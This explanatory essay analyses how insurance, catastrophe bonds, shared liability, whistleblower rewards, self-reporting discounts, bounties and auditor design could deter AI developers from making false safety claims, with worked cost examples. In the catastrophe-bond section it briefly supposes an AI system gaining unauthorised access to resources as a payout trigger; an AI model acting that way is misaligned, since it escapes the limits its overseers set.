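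An insurer charges a premium in advance. The client pays the first part of any loss, called the deductible, and the insurer absorbs the rest without seeking repayment. Insurance therefore deters mainly through its price. As Trout notes, companies cannot insure against harm they cause on purpose. But if a developer obtained cover with a false safety claim, the insurer could usually cancel the policy on discovering the lie. If the law required developers to have cover in order to sell, cancellation would work like a suspension.

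Suppose a precaution costs c, lowers the price of cover by s and lowers the chance of a disaster by p. If the developer would itself lose K in a disaster, the precaution pays for itself when

s + p·K ≥ c.

A third party's money does not increase K. It can deter the developer through s, but only if the price of cover depends on what the developer does. It can also give the third party a reason to monitor the developer. Compulsory insurance and retrospective premiums are already used in other industries, while catastrophe bonds for AI and shared residual liability are proposals.

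| Design | Whose money is at risk | What releases it | What the developer pays beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer's | The developer's liability for harm that the policy covers | A yearly premium |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors', held in escrow | An event that the bond defines | A yearly coupon |
| Shared residual liability | Rival developers' | Damages beyond what the responsible developer can pay | Nothing |
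| Retrospective premium | Other operators' | Damages beyond the responsible operator's insurance | Nothing |

### Compulsory insurance or minimum assets

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) compares two rules for people who could cause more harm than they can pay for. A minimum asset requirement allows only people who own at least a set amount to take part in the activity, while compulsory insurance also allows people who own less to take part if they buy cover for the shortfall.

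An asset requirement excludes people with few assets, including some who ought to take part. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity causes harm of 100 one time in ten, however careful people are. The expected harm is 10, so the activity is worthwhile only for people who gain more than that. A third of people gain 15 and the rest gain 5. Requiring assets of 50 discourages everyone who gains 5, but it also excludes people who would gain 15 and own less than 50. Requiring full insurance, which costs 10, also discourages those who gain 5, but it allows anyone who gains 15 and can afford the premium to take part.

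When people can reduce the risk by taking care, the comparison depends on whether insurers can observe that care. If they can, careful clients pay less, and Shavell proves that the best insurance rule is better than the best asset rule. If they cannot, insurance may make clients less careful. This moral hazard usually arises because the insurer pays part of the loss, but Shavell points out that the premium alone can cause it. For example, suppose a company with $50 million in assets could cause $100 million of harm, and could cut the chance of harm from 15 to 10 per cent by spending $2.49 million on a precaution. The precaution saves it $2.5 million on average, so the company takes it. If the law makes the company buy $10 million of cover for $1.5 million, it has only $48.5 million left to lose. The precaution then saves it $2.43 million on average, so the company stops taking it.

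Shavell's model is about individuals, but he also considers firms. A firm can borrow against future profits, so an insurance premium should not stop a worthwhile business, and requiring full cover is best if insurers can observe how much care the firm takes. He argues that insurance requirements tend to do harm when the likely victims are the firm's own customers, who can take the danger into account when they buy. A mandate for AI developers would therefore be most useful for harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

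Another assumption is that care changes the chance of an accident but not its size. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume instead that care changes the size but not the chance, and find that it can be best to ban people from an activity if they could not pay for the harm. AI developers can affect both the chance and the size, since testing a model may prevent an accident and shutting it down quickly may contain one.

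### Leaking fuel tanks

The clearest evidence that insurance priced by risk prevents accidents comes from American petrol stations. Underground tanks of bare steel corrode and leak fuel into groundwater. In the late 1980s, federal rules began requiring owners to carry $1 million of cover per leak, from an insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged owners a small flat fee, typically $100 per tank a year, and met most of the cost from a tax on fuel. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

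Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states over 14 years. After the change, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 per cent relative to the other two states. They estimate that Michigan avoided over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

Private insurers charged according to risk. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost at most $3,000 extra, and the savings on premiums over 30 years were worth more than $5,300 at the time of purchase. A previous leak added 10 to 20 per cent to the premium. Owners responded by closing or replacing old tanks sooner.

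The comparison is unusually clean because owners could not sort themselves into the two systems. The state fund was cheaper for everyone, so owners bought private insurance only where no fund was available. However, Yin and colleagues compared two kinds of insurance, and found that a price that follows the risk prevents more accidents than a flat fee does. They did not test whether insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones who face full liability. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can also do better than fines, because small firms escape fines by going bankrupt.

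The insurers needed little expert work to set these prices, because anyone can verify a tank's age, material and number of walls. They also relied on the state to find leaks. Inspectors in Michigan and Illinois visited 30 to 40 per cent of sites a year, and an owner who hid a suspected leak faced a penalty of $11,000 a day.

Gabriel Weil, in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, suggests basing insurance premiums for AI on the computing power used to train a model, its safety test results and how widely people use it. Computing power and usage are relatively easy to verify, but they mostly measure the size of the business. Test results are claims that experts have to check in the running example. If the insurer checks 20 claims a year and the regulator checks 30 others, they catch as many lies as a regulator that checks 50, provided that the insurer reports what it finds, but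 the 50 checks still take 2,000 hours.

A premium that depends on reported test results also gives developers another reason to lie. If a good result halves a premium of $160 million, inventing that result saves the developer $80 million. That is the largest gain the regulator can deter under the $100 million cap, even if it checks every claim.

### Doubts about regulation by insurance

Insurers have a mixed record as private regulators. Trout cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. But Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that American drivers who let their insurers monitor them, in return for a possible discount, became 30 per cent safer. The dispute is about how often insurers will monitor their customers this closely.

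Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers often make their clients safer. According to Trout's account of *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), an insurer that teaches its clients to be safer may lose them to a competitor that can now offer a lower price. Insurers that compete for market share may also charge too little. Some have helped clients avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information, which protects the client in court without protecting anyone else.

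In 2025 Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied similar doubts to AI, drawing on the record of insurance against cyberattacks. According to Trout, they found that insurers reduced clients' liability by hiring lawyers who buried damning information, while the risk of harm grew. They also expect insurers to have trouble judging how careful a particular AI company is, and to rely instead on its size and line of business.

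Cyber insurers have usually set the overall level of premiums well. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums that year. But even if premiums are right on average, they give a client no reason to improve its security unless doing so lowers its own premium.

Trout accepts that pricing the risk of each AI company's technology will be very hard, but argues that even a crude premium based on size would discourage companies from deploying risky systems as widely. Insurers can also refuse cover to companies without basic protections, as cyber insurers do with clients that don't require multi-factor authentication. Trout prefers strict liability for AI partly because a company that is liable whether or not it was careless gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

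Weil argues for relying on insurers because a certifier hired by a developer loses little by being lenient, while an insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay the claims. His main example is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments because they paid when buildings burned. An AI insurer would have as much assessment work to do as a certifier and could hire the same specialists, but they would answer to a company that loses money if they are wrong.

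This answers the worry about lenient certifiers better than Schwarcz and Wolff's objection, because cyber insurers also had their own capital at stake and still found it hard to tell careful clients from careless ones. Weil acknowledges that bearing the risk is not sufficient, and would also require insurers to hold enough capital and clients to pay part of each loss.

Weil concedes that premiums will hardly reflect the risk of the most extreme catastrophes. An insurer cannot lose more than its capital, and if it ignores a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, it has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim for it. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the extreme risks.

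Insurers have sometimes estimated the risk of rare disasters better than governments have. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas a US government report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events supported the insurers' estimate. But before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers price dangers they have recognised fairly well, even when the probability is uncertain, and fail badly with dangers they have not thought of.

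### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout thinks a badly designed insurance mandate would achieve little. If the law required many AI companies to hold about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes, put little effort into each policy and wait for claims before working out the right price.

He recommends requiring at least $2 billion of insurance, only from the few most advanced developers and only for named catastrophes. The policy could not exclude, for example, biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. He would also bar captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because the developer would still be paying with its own money and no outsider would have judged the risk.

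Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit a year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for typical cyber cover. The table assumes that a rate of 8 per cent would also apply to $2 billion of cover. It uses the earlier example of a developer with $2 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 billion of harm in a year, and shows whether insurance would lead the developer to buy a $60 million safeguard that removes the risk.

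| Insurance | Saving on premium (s) | Saving on the developer's own expected loss (p·K) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $20 million | $20 million |
| $2 billion of cover for $160 million, whatever the developer does | None | $18 million | $18 million |
| $2 billion of cover, priced at the insurer's expected loss | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| $2 billion of cover for $160 million, or half that with the safeguard | $80 million | $18 million | $98 million |
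| $20 billion of cover, priced at the insurer's expected loss | $200 million | None | $200 million |

As in Shavell's model, a developer that must buy cover at a uniform price is slightly less careful than one with no cover. If the premium only equals the insurer's expected loss, $2 billion of cover is too little to make the safeguard worthwhile. A high premium with a discount of just over a quarter for developers that have the safeguard would be enough. A high premium therefore helps only if the insurer can confirm that the safeguard is in place and works.

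Trout doubts that insurers would willingly sell much more than $500 million of cover to one developer. He would push developers to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its clients, and threaten to make insurance companies create a joint pool if the developers did not. Most of the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. A mutual's owners benefit directly when losses fall, and a mutual with no competitors keeps the benefit of its safety research.

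A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, including experts whom regulators struggle to hire. But those engineers would be judging their own employers or their employers' rivals. The mutual would also have few members to share a loss. If five developers each paid $160 million a year, one $2 billion claim would use up two and a half years of premiums, so the mutual would need outside capital from the start.

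### Catastrophe bonds

Investors already cover some hurricane and earthquake losses through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. A developer would set up a separate company that sells the bond to investors and keeps their money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon. If the catastrophe defined in the bond happened, the separate company would use some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount. Otherwise, they would get their money back when the bond matured.

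Because the money is already in escrow, victims do not depend on an insurer staying solvent. But every dollar of coverage ties up a dollar of capital, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to back many unrelated risks.

AI Frontiers estimates that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would want an extra return of four to six times that amount, because the risk is new and hard to model. The coupon would then be 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise between $350 million and $500 million, and the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

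The yield reflects both how dangerous investors think a developer is and how much extra return they demand for bearing uncertainty, so it isn't a direct measure of the danger they see. A 12 per cent coupon could mean that investors expect to lose 2 per cent and want another 10 for the uncertainty, or that they expect to lose 4 per cent and want another 8. Comparing the yields of two developers' bonds with identical terms would be more informative.

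The yield would also do little to change a developer's conduct at the initial scale. Suppose a safeguard cuts the expected loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and the coupon falls from 12 per cent to 6 per cent. On $100 million of bonds, the developer saves $6 million a year. For the savings to cover a safeguard that costs $20 million a year, the developer would need $333 million of bonds, almost as much as the low estimate for the whole industry.

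Investors could not see the safeguard themselves. AI Frontiers therefore proposes a Catastrophic Risk Index, which independent assessors would base on audits of each developer, and a coupon surcharge that moves with the index. Experts would still do the checking, but every investor could use the same assessment. Without the surcharge, the coupon would not respond to anything the developer did after selling the bond.

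The choice of trigger matters as much as the price. A court award of damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources, would release the money quickly but might not correspond to real harm. Basing the trigger on total losses across the industry would avoid arguments about whose model was responsible, but would weaken each developer's reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two, so that a technical failure puts the money on hold until a court confirms liability.

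Under a related proposal for AI risk bonds, each developer would define its own trigger, and investors would demand a higher yield if the trigger was weak. That should discourage vague wording. But investors lose their money less often when the trigger is narrow, so they should accept a lower yield for it. Developers and investors would then both prefer a bond that rarely pays victims, which is a reason for a regulator to write the trigger.

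An AI catastrophe would probably also cause AI shares to fall, so investors could lose on their bonds and shares at once. Hurricanes seldom have that effect. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could offset the risk by betting against technology shares.

### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would pay the rest. American states use a similar arrangement for insurance companies, which contribute when a competitor becomes insolvent.

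Suppose the developer in the example of the $60 million safeguard had four rivals with equal shares. Each rival would owe $4.5 billion after the $20 billion disaster, or $45 million a year on average. The developer still would not buy the safeguard, which saves it only $20 million, but the rivals together would save $180 million. None of them would pay the whole $60 million alone, but if they split the cost, each would pay $15 million to save $45 million. Friedman expects developers to make agreements of this kind on safety practices, independent audits and shared safety tools. He suggests an exemption from competition law to remove any doubt that such agreements are legal.

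The guarantee could make a developer less careful, because its rivals would bear some of the consequences. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the responsible developer pay until it has nothing left, with its rivals covering only the rest. The developer would then lose as much as it would have without the guarantee. He also considers helping a developer earlier if its collapse might do more harm, for example if a less careful competitor took over its technology. Rivals could provide that help as a loan.

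Each developer's share would depend on a formula for riskiness that could include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue. These are easy to check, but they measure how big a developer is. A developer that spent more on safety would owe less only if the formula also counted safety practices, which experts would have to verify.

One advantage of Friedman's scheme over a public inspectorate is that the rivals already employ many of the people who can judge an advanced model. But the rivals would need access to each other's unreleased models and security weaknesses, which competitors have good reason to withhold. They would also share an interest in keeping damages low, because every developer pays for a proven catastrophe and none gains by helping victims prove it. Friedman accepts that the scheme depends on courts finding developers liable. It would also do nothing about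 a false safety claim that has harmed nobody.

### Retrospective premiums in nuclear power

American nuclear operators have had to help pay for one another's accidents since Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act in 1975. Each site has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator owes a retrospective premium of up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, with annual instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor. These premiums could raise $15 billion from about 95 reactors. Operators must show in advance that they could pay, for instance with a letter of credit or securities in escrow.

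Nobody has yet collected these premiums. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer. Owners would owe the same amount for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one. If a large enough accident happened somewhere in the industry once in a thousand years, the average cost would be at most $158,000 a year per reactor, too little to influence how anyone runs a plant.

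The first layer does respond to conduct. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the private cover, employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants and add surcharges to the premium. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's findings. This suggests insurers can judge individual plants, though they work alongside a public regulator that has its own inspectors.

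Operators also watch one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island. It inspects plants and shares good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the Institute once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by sending the board and the Commission its warnings that had been ignored. Trout attributes the success of this self-regulation to peer pressure, the industry's dependence on public trust and the constant threat of government action. These pressures probably mattered more than the retrospective premium, since another accident could have turned the public against every reactor.

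Trout would apply the nuclear model to events in which AI caused a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a limit, and nobody else would be liable. Insurers could then offer more cover, because they would not have to hold capital against several policies for the same event. He thinks a limit much above $200 billion would lead developers to do less business, with little gain in safety.

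Retrospective premiums would be harder to collect from AI developers than from nuclear operators. Five developers would each have to owe $3 billion to match the nuclear total. The disaster that triggered the payment could also drive away the customers and investors they would need to pay it, whereas most utilities could keep selling electricity. Making each developer hold its $3 billion in escrow would remove that danger, but it would cost each of them $180 million a year at the cost of capital assumed for the developer's own bond.

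## Raising the chance of detection without more expert hours

Insurers and rival developers can increase the amount at stake, but a false claim also becomes less profitable when someone is more likely to expose it. Besides random audits, a regulator can use what other people already know. The employees who ran a safety test usually know whether the developer described it correctly. Managers often know too, and outside researchers or competitors may have good reason to suspect a false claim. A regulator with access to this information needs fewer checks of its own.

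Suppose that insiders expose a false claim with probability w, whether or not an auditor checks it. The lie survives only if insiders and auditors both miss it, so it does not pay when

[1 − (1 − w)·(1 − a·d)]·L ≥ g.

If w is 0.2 in the running example, insiders alone create an effective penalty of $20 million, which equals the gain, so the minimum audit rate falls from 25 per cent to zero. For larger gains the regulator still needs audits, and the insiders save it less work.

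| Gain from one false claim | Audit rate without insiders | Audit rate with insiders | Expert hours saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25 per cent | None | 2,000 |
| $40 million | 50 per cent | 31 per cent | 1,500 |
| $60 million | 75 per cent | 63 per cent | 1,000 |
| $80 million | 100 per cent | 94 per cent | 500 |

The saving shrinks because frequent audits would have caught many of the same lies. Insiders also raise the largest gain that the capped fine can deter by only $4 million, from $80 million to $84 million. The value of 0.2 is illustrative and covers only reports that end in a proven violation.

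### Rewards for whistleblowers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known reward programme. It must pay people who volunteer original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. They receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, from a fund financed by violators' payments, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In fiscal 2026 the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, up from $60 million to 48 people the year before, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

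In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers to see what such an office would need. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. At least 87 per cent had moral reasons for reporting, while money played a part for only 27 per cent. But only four of the 30 used a legal channel that could have paid them, so the sample provides little evidence of how well rewards work. For that, Beri and Baker rely on experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report.

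Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases. Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43 per cent of the whistleblowers, and doubt that anyone would act on the report discouraged at least 40 per cent. The sample includes only people who spoke up anyway and whose cases became famous, so it cannot show how often insiders stay silent, which a regulator would need to know to estimate w.

A reward has to make up for what the insider risks. Suppose an engineer would lose $10 million in future pay if the employer retaliated, and sees a 60 per cent chance of retaliation and a 25 per cent chance that a tip leads to a fine the regulator collects. An engineer motivated only by money would need a reward of $24 million, or 24 per cent of a $100 million fine. Beri and Baker suggest going above 30 per cent for AI, because staff at the leading developers may be giving up very lucrative careers.

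The liability cap therefore limits rewards as well as fines. California's SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation but offers them no reward. If it offered 30 per cent of the fine, the reward for a maximum fine of $1 million would be $300,000, and a single fine of that maximum amount would not cross the SEC's threshold for paying rewards. Insolvency can also limit rewards. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower saved the SEC's staff a great deal of time but received nothing because the agency had collected no money. A bond in escrow would make both the fine and the reward more certain.

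Sorting the tips also takes staff time. The SEC received about 27,000 in fiscal 2025, of which two people sent roughly 12,000. Excluding theirs, it received about 300 tips for each person it rewarded that year, although most awards relate to earlier tips. Beri and Baker cite complaints that 30 to 50 employees are too few for this work. Suppose an AI whistleblower office receives 100 tips a year about one developer. Generalists dismiss 80, experts spend five hours on each of the other 20, and five of those deserve a full 40-hour check. The experts work 300 hours, far fewer than the 2,000 that the tips save when the gain is $20 million. If tips became ten times as numerous and no better, the experts would work 3,000 hours, more than the tips save. This is a real possibility, because *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers already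 attribute a surge of tips to AI.

Rewards also attract false tips. Beri and Baker argue that these weaken compliance only if they lead to fines, because a developer that expects to be fined whatever it does has less reason to be honest. The office therefore needs experts to check serious tips thoroughly, even if it saves their time on other steps.

### Lower fines for developers that report themselves

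The developer is often the first to learn that one of its claims is false. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much a regulator should fine people who confess. In their model, an authority examines people with probability p, and those it finds guilty pay s. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller sum r and is not examined. People confess if r is no more than p·s, the average penalty for keeping quiet. If r equals p·s, breaking the rule costs the same on average as before, so deterrence does not change, but the authority has fewer people to examine.

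If the chance of detection is 20 per cent and the fine is $100 million, a developer that reports its own false claim should pay $20 million, a discount of 80 per cent.

Self-reporting saves expert hours only when violators confess, so it saves none if the fine already deters every lie. If the developer reports 40 false claims, the regulator saves 400 hours, the same as it saves by skipping 40 claims that admit a weakness. But a developer that gained $30 million from each lie could treat a $20 million fine as the price of lying. The regulator would also have to make the developer correct each claim, which would cost the developer whatever it still hoped to gain. If $10 million of that gain is still to come and staying silent costs $20 million on average, the developer will confess only if the fine for confessing is $10 million or less.

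Reporting discounts work better for honest mistakes. A developer that finds a test error after publishing the result has benefited from it unintentionally, and a modest but certain fine gives the developer a reason to report it.

Whistleblower rewards make confession more attractive. If insiders expose one lie in five and the regulator also audits a quarter of claims, the chance of detection is 36 per cent, and the fine for a self-reported violation can rise to $36 million. A manager who knows that an engineer could collect $30 million by reporting first has a reason to confess quickly. Kaplow and Shavell add that the discount for confessing should shrink as evidence accumulates, so a developer that confesses after the auditors arrive should get little.

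They also show that confession lets an authority threaten prison but rarely impose it, because only people who stay silent face it. The same reasoning applies to suspending sales. If an authority audits 10 per cent of claims and threatens a $100 million fine and a three-day suspension, a developer of OpenAI's size that stays silent would lose about $21 million on average. It could instead confess and pay $21 million, and its users would keep the service.

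Experts still have to check some confessions, because a developer might confess to a small violation to hide a larger one. Suppose the fine is $20 million for reporting an invented test result and $10 million for reporting an exaggerated one. A developer that invented a result saves $10 million by confessing only to exaggeration, but risks another $90 million if the regulator finds out. To make a full confession worthwhile, the regulator has to expose one in nine of these partial confessions, which means checking about 14 per cent of the reported exaggerations. Each confession saves only 10 expert hours on average, a quarter of a 40-hour check. If experts spend more than that confirming each report, the scheme uses more of their time than it saves.

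Kaplow and Shavell thought that penalty discounts were often too small in practice to induce self-reporting. The SEC said in November 2026 that prompt self-reporting can influence its charges and penalties, according to Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). A published discount figure would be more useful to a developer deciding whether to report, because the developer could compare it with what it would expect to pay if it stayed silent.

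### Bounties for proving a violation

Under a bounty, a private party investigates, proves the violation before a court or panel, and takes a share of the fine, whereas a whistleblower gives the regulator information and leaves it to investigate. American law already allows something close to a bounty when companies defraud the government. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered if the government joins the case.

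The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a broader version, the fine-insured bounty. Everyone covered by the rule must carry insurance that pays the fine, so whoever proves a violation gets paid even if the violator is bankrupt. Extinction Bounties, a website that advocates bounties to deter dangerous AI development, is based on the premise that nobody can reliably align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with human goals. A bounty on false safety claims does not depend on that premise. The website presents its penalties as illustrations, and no country uses fine-insured bounties for AI.

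In the inspection game, a larger fine did not reduce the share of false claims. With bounties it does, because a bounty hunter's reward rises with the fine. Suppose a check costs $20,000 and the bounty is 10 per cent of a $100 million fine. Hunters keep checking as long as more than 0.25 per cent of claims are false, compared with 2.5 per cent for the regulator that valued a catch at $1 million. Doubling the fine would halve the hunters' threshold.

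But hunters who pick claims blindly do not reduce the expert workload. To deter a developer with a $20 million gain, they must together check a quarter of its claims, which takes the same 2,000 hours as before and probably the same specialists. It may take even more hours, since rival teams might check the same claim. William Landes and Richard Posner warned in 1975 that private enforcers would enforce too much when fines are very large. Bounties save hours only when hunters already know where to look. A security researcher who uses a model every day may happen to notice that it refuses dangerous requests less reliably than its developer claimed, but nobody outside the company can find out that way that it cut an internal test short.

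If the bounty is $10 million and the fine is $100 million, a hunter with proof could sell the developer silence for $50 million, and both would gain. A $90 million bounty leaves little room for such a deal but encourages many more teams to duplicate one another's checks. The bounty must stay below the fine because otherwise, as Beri and Baker point out, a company and an insider could stage a violation, collect the reward and split the surplus. Experts would still have to judge the evidence in each case, which may take longer than an ordinary check because both sides will hire their own specialists.

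### Challenges backed by a deposit

A regulator could also let outsiders post a deposit to have its experts examine a claim, much as some computing networks let anyone dispute an answer in the same way. If the experts found the claim false, the challenger would get the deposit back, plus a reward from the fine. If they found it true, the challenger would lose the deposit, which could pay for the experts' time.

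With a reward of $5 million and a deposit of $500,000, a challenge is worthwhile if the challenger sees more than a 9 per cent chance of winning. Cutting the deposit to $20,000, the cost of a check, lowers that threshold to 0.4 per cent, so speculative challenges would become more common.

Having experts check only disputed claims saves time if challengers dispute false claims more often than true ones. Deterring a $20 million gain requires a 25 per cent chance that experts check any given false claim, but it does not require them to check true claims. If challengers dispute a quarter of false claims and 2 per cent of true ones, an honest developer faces four challenges a year. Checking these takes 160 hours, or 400 if disputed claims are hard enough to need 100 hours each, instead of the 2,000 needed to check a quarter of all claims. If challengers cannot tell true claims from false ones,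 they have to dispute a quarter of both, which saves no expert time.

The best-informed challengers have mixed motives. A competitor would willingly lose a $500,000 deposit to delay a rival's launch by ten days, so a challenge alone should not delay a launch. A deposit large enough to discourage competitors would shut out academics and most employees. An employee with evidence would usually do better to send a tip, which costs nothing.

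Like the regulator in the inspection game, challengers stop looking if every claim proves true for several years. A lack of challenges could then mean that the claims are sound or that nobody has read them. Some random audits would have to continue, to check both the challengers and the developer.

### Hiding more and looking less

These methods all depend on the information existing and on someone outside the developer's control being able to get it, and a developer can influence both conditions. In 1990 the economist Arun Malik studied offenders who spend money to avoid detection. The larger the fine, the more they spend, so the largest possible fine may not be the best one.

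Suppose the regulator relies entirely on insiders, who expose one lie in five. For $6 million, the developer can halve the chance of exposure by confining a test to a few well-paid employees and keeping the details out of writing. With a $40 million fine, hiding would reduce the expected fine by only $4 million, so the developer would not do it. With a $100 million fine, hiding reduces the expected fine by $10 million. The lie then costs the developer $16 million on average, including the cost of hiding it, and is profitable again. The larger fine still deters more than the smaller one, under which a lie costs $8 million on average, but hiding weakens its effect. Restoring deterrence would take either a $140 million fine, which the cap rules out, or 12 random audits a year, which would take 480 expert hours.

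A reporting discount solves part of this problem. If the regulator lowers the fine for a confession from $20 million to $16 million, a developer that would have hidden its lie has no reason to, and nobody wastes $6 million on secrecy. But lying is still profitable, because it now costs the developer only $16 million. The discount is therefore most useful alongside the 12 audits, which would allow the regulator to raise the fine for a confession back to $20 million.

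Discounts do less to persuade a developer to look for problems. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating their products. Test records can help a company prove that it was careful, but they can also help victims prove that the product injured them and that the company knew of the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages. Makers of drugs and chemicals have the same reason to avoid testing, but regulators require them to test. Ramakrishnan considers the problem especially serious for AI because society depends on developers to discover risks that nobody yet understands well.

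Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that one of its claims is false, and could check for $1 million. If it doesn't check, its average penalty is $2 million, a tenth of the $20 million that a false claim costs on average. If it checks and confesses when the claim is false, it pays the $1 million plus, on average, a tenth of the fine for a confession. It will check only if that fine is at most $10 million, half of what Kaplow and Shavell's rule would set.

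Now suppose a developer that did not know its claim was false pays $20 million instead of $100 million. Ignorance then costs it $400,000 on average, so it will not spend $1 million on checking, even if the regulator waives the whole penalty for developers that confess. Laws are often more lenient towards ignorance in this way. Under SB 53's good-faith exemption, for example, a developer that avoided a revealing test is in a better position than one that ran the test and ignored the result.

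Developers must face a penalty for failing to investigate possible harms. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that cause harm after failing to investigate it or to employ independent evaluators, and could make directors personally liable if the harm is catastrophic. He doubts that these changes would be enough, since they apply only after someone has been hurt, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and let independent parties verify that they do.

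A duty to test also takes little work to enforce. If a test costs $1 million and the fine for skipping it is $100 million, the regulator has to check only one test record in 100, provided that a check always reveals a missing test. Deciding which tests to require is harder, as it is with bonds that a developer forfeits only over facts in its records.

### Who pays the auditor

The detection rate d depends on whether auditors want to find violations and are willing to report them. Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues studied private pollution auditors in Gujarat in an experiment published in 2013. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat a sample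 of their measurements. Later they also paid these auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80 per cent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of the fee cannot be separated from that of the repeated measurements. If a second auditor repeats one in five of the 50 checks in the running example, the expert workload rises by 400 hours. That is worthwhile if it stops auditors from approving false claims, since raising the detection rate from 0.4 to 0.8 would save 2,000 hours.

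AI auditors are at least as dependent on the companies they examine. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded and staff many of the organisations that test those developers' models, and that some probably still own shares in their former employers. Developers also grant access voluntarily, so an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding risks losing it. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose an official body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

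Paying auditors for each violation they find can drive good auditors out of the market. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which auditors choose whether to invest in good methods, and AI companies see that choice before deciding how careful to be. Companies behave safely when they face a good auditor, so that auditor finds no violations, earns no rewards and cannot recover its investment. Eventually only poor auditors remain and companies go back to taking risks.

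Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor a fee and taking it back if the auditor missed a violation it should have caught. In their model, the government cannot tell good auditors from poor ones, but the fee sustains good ones if it at least covers the extra cost of good methods. The scheme does not eliminate unsafe behaviour, because auditors sometimes become complacent. It can also slow companies down for little benefit if the real risks are low.

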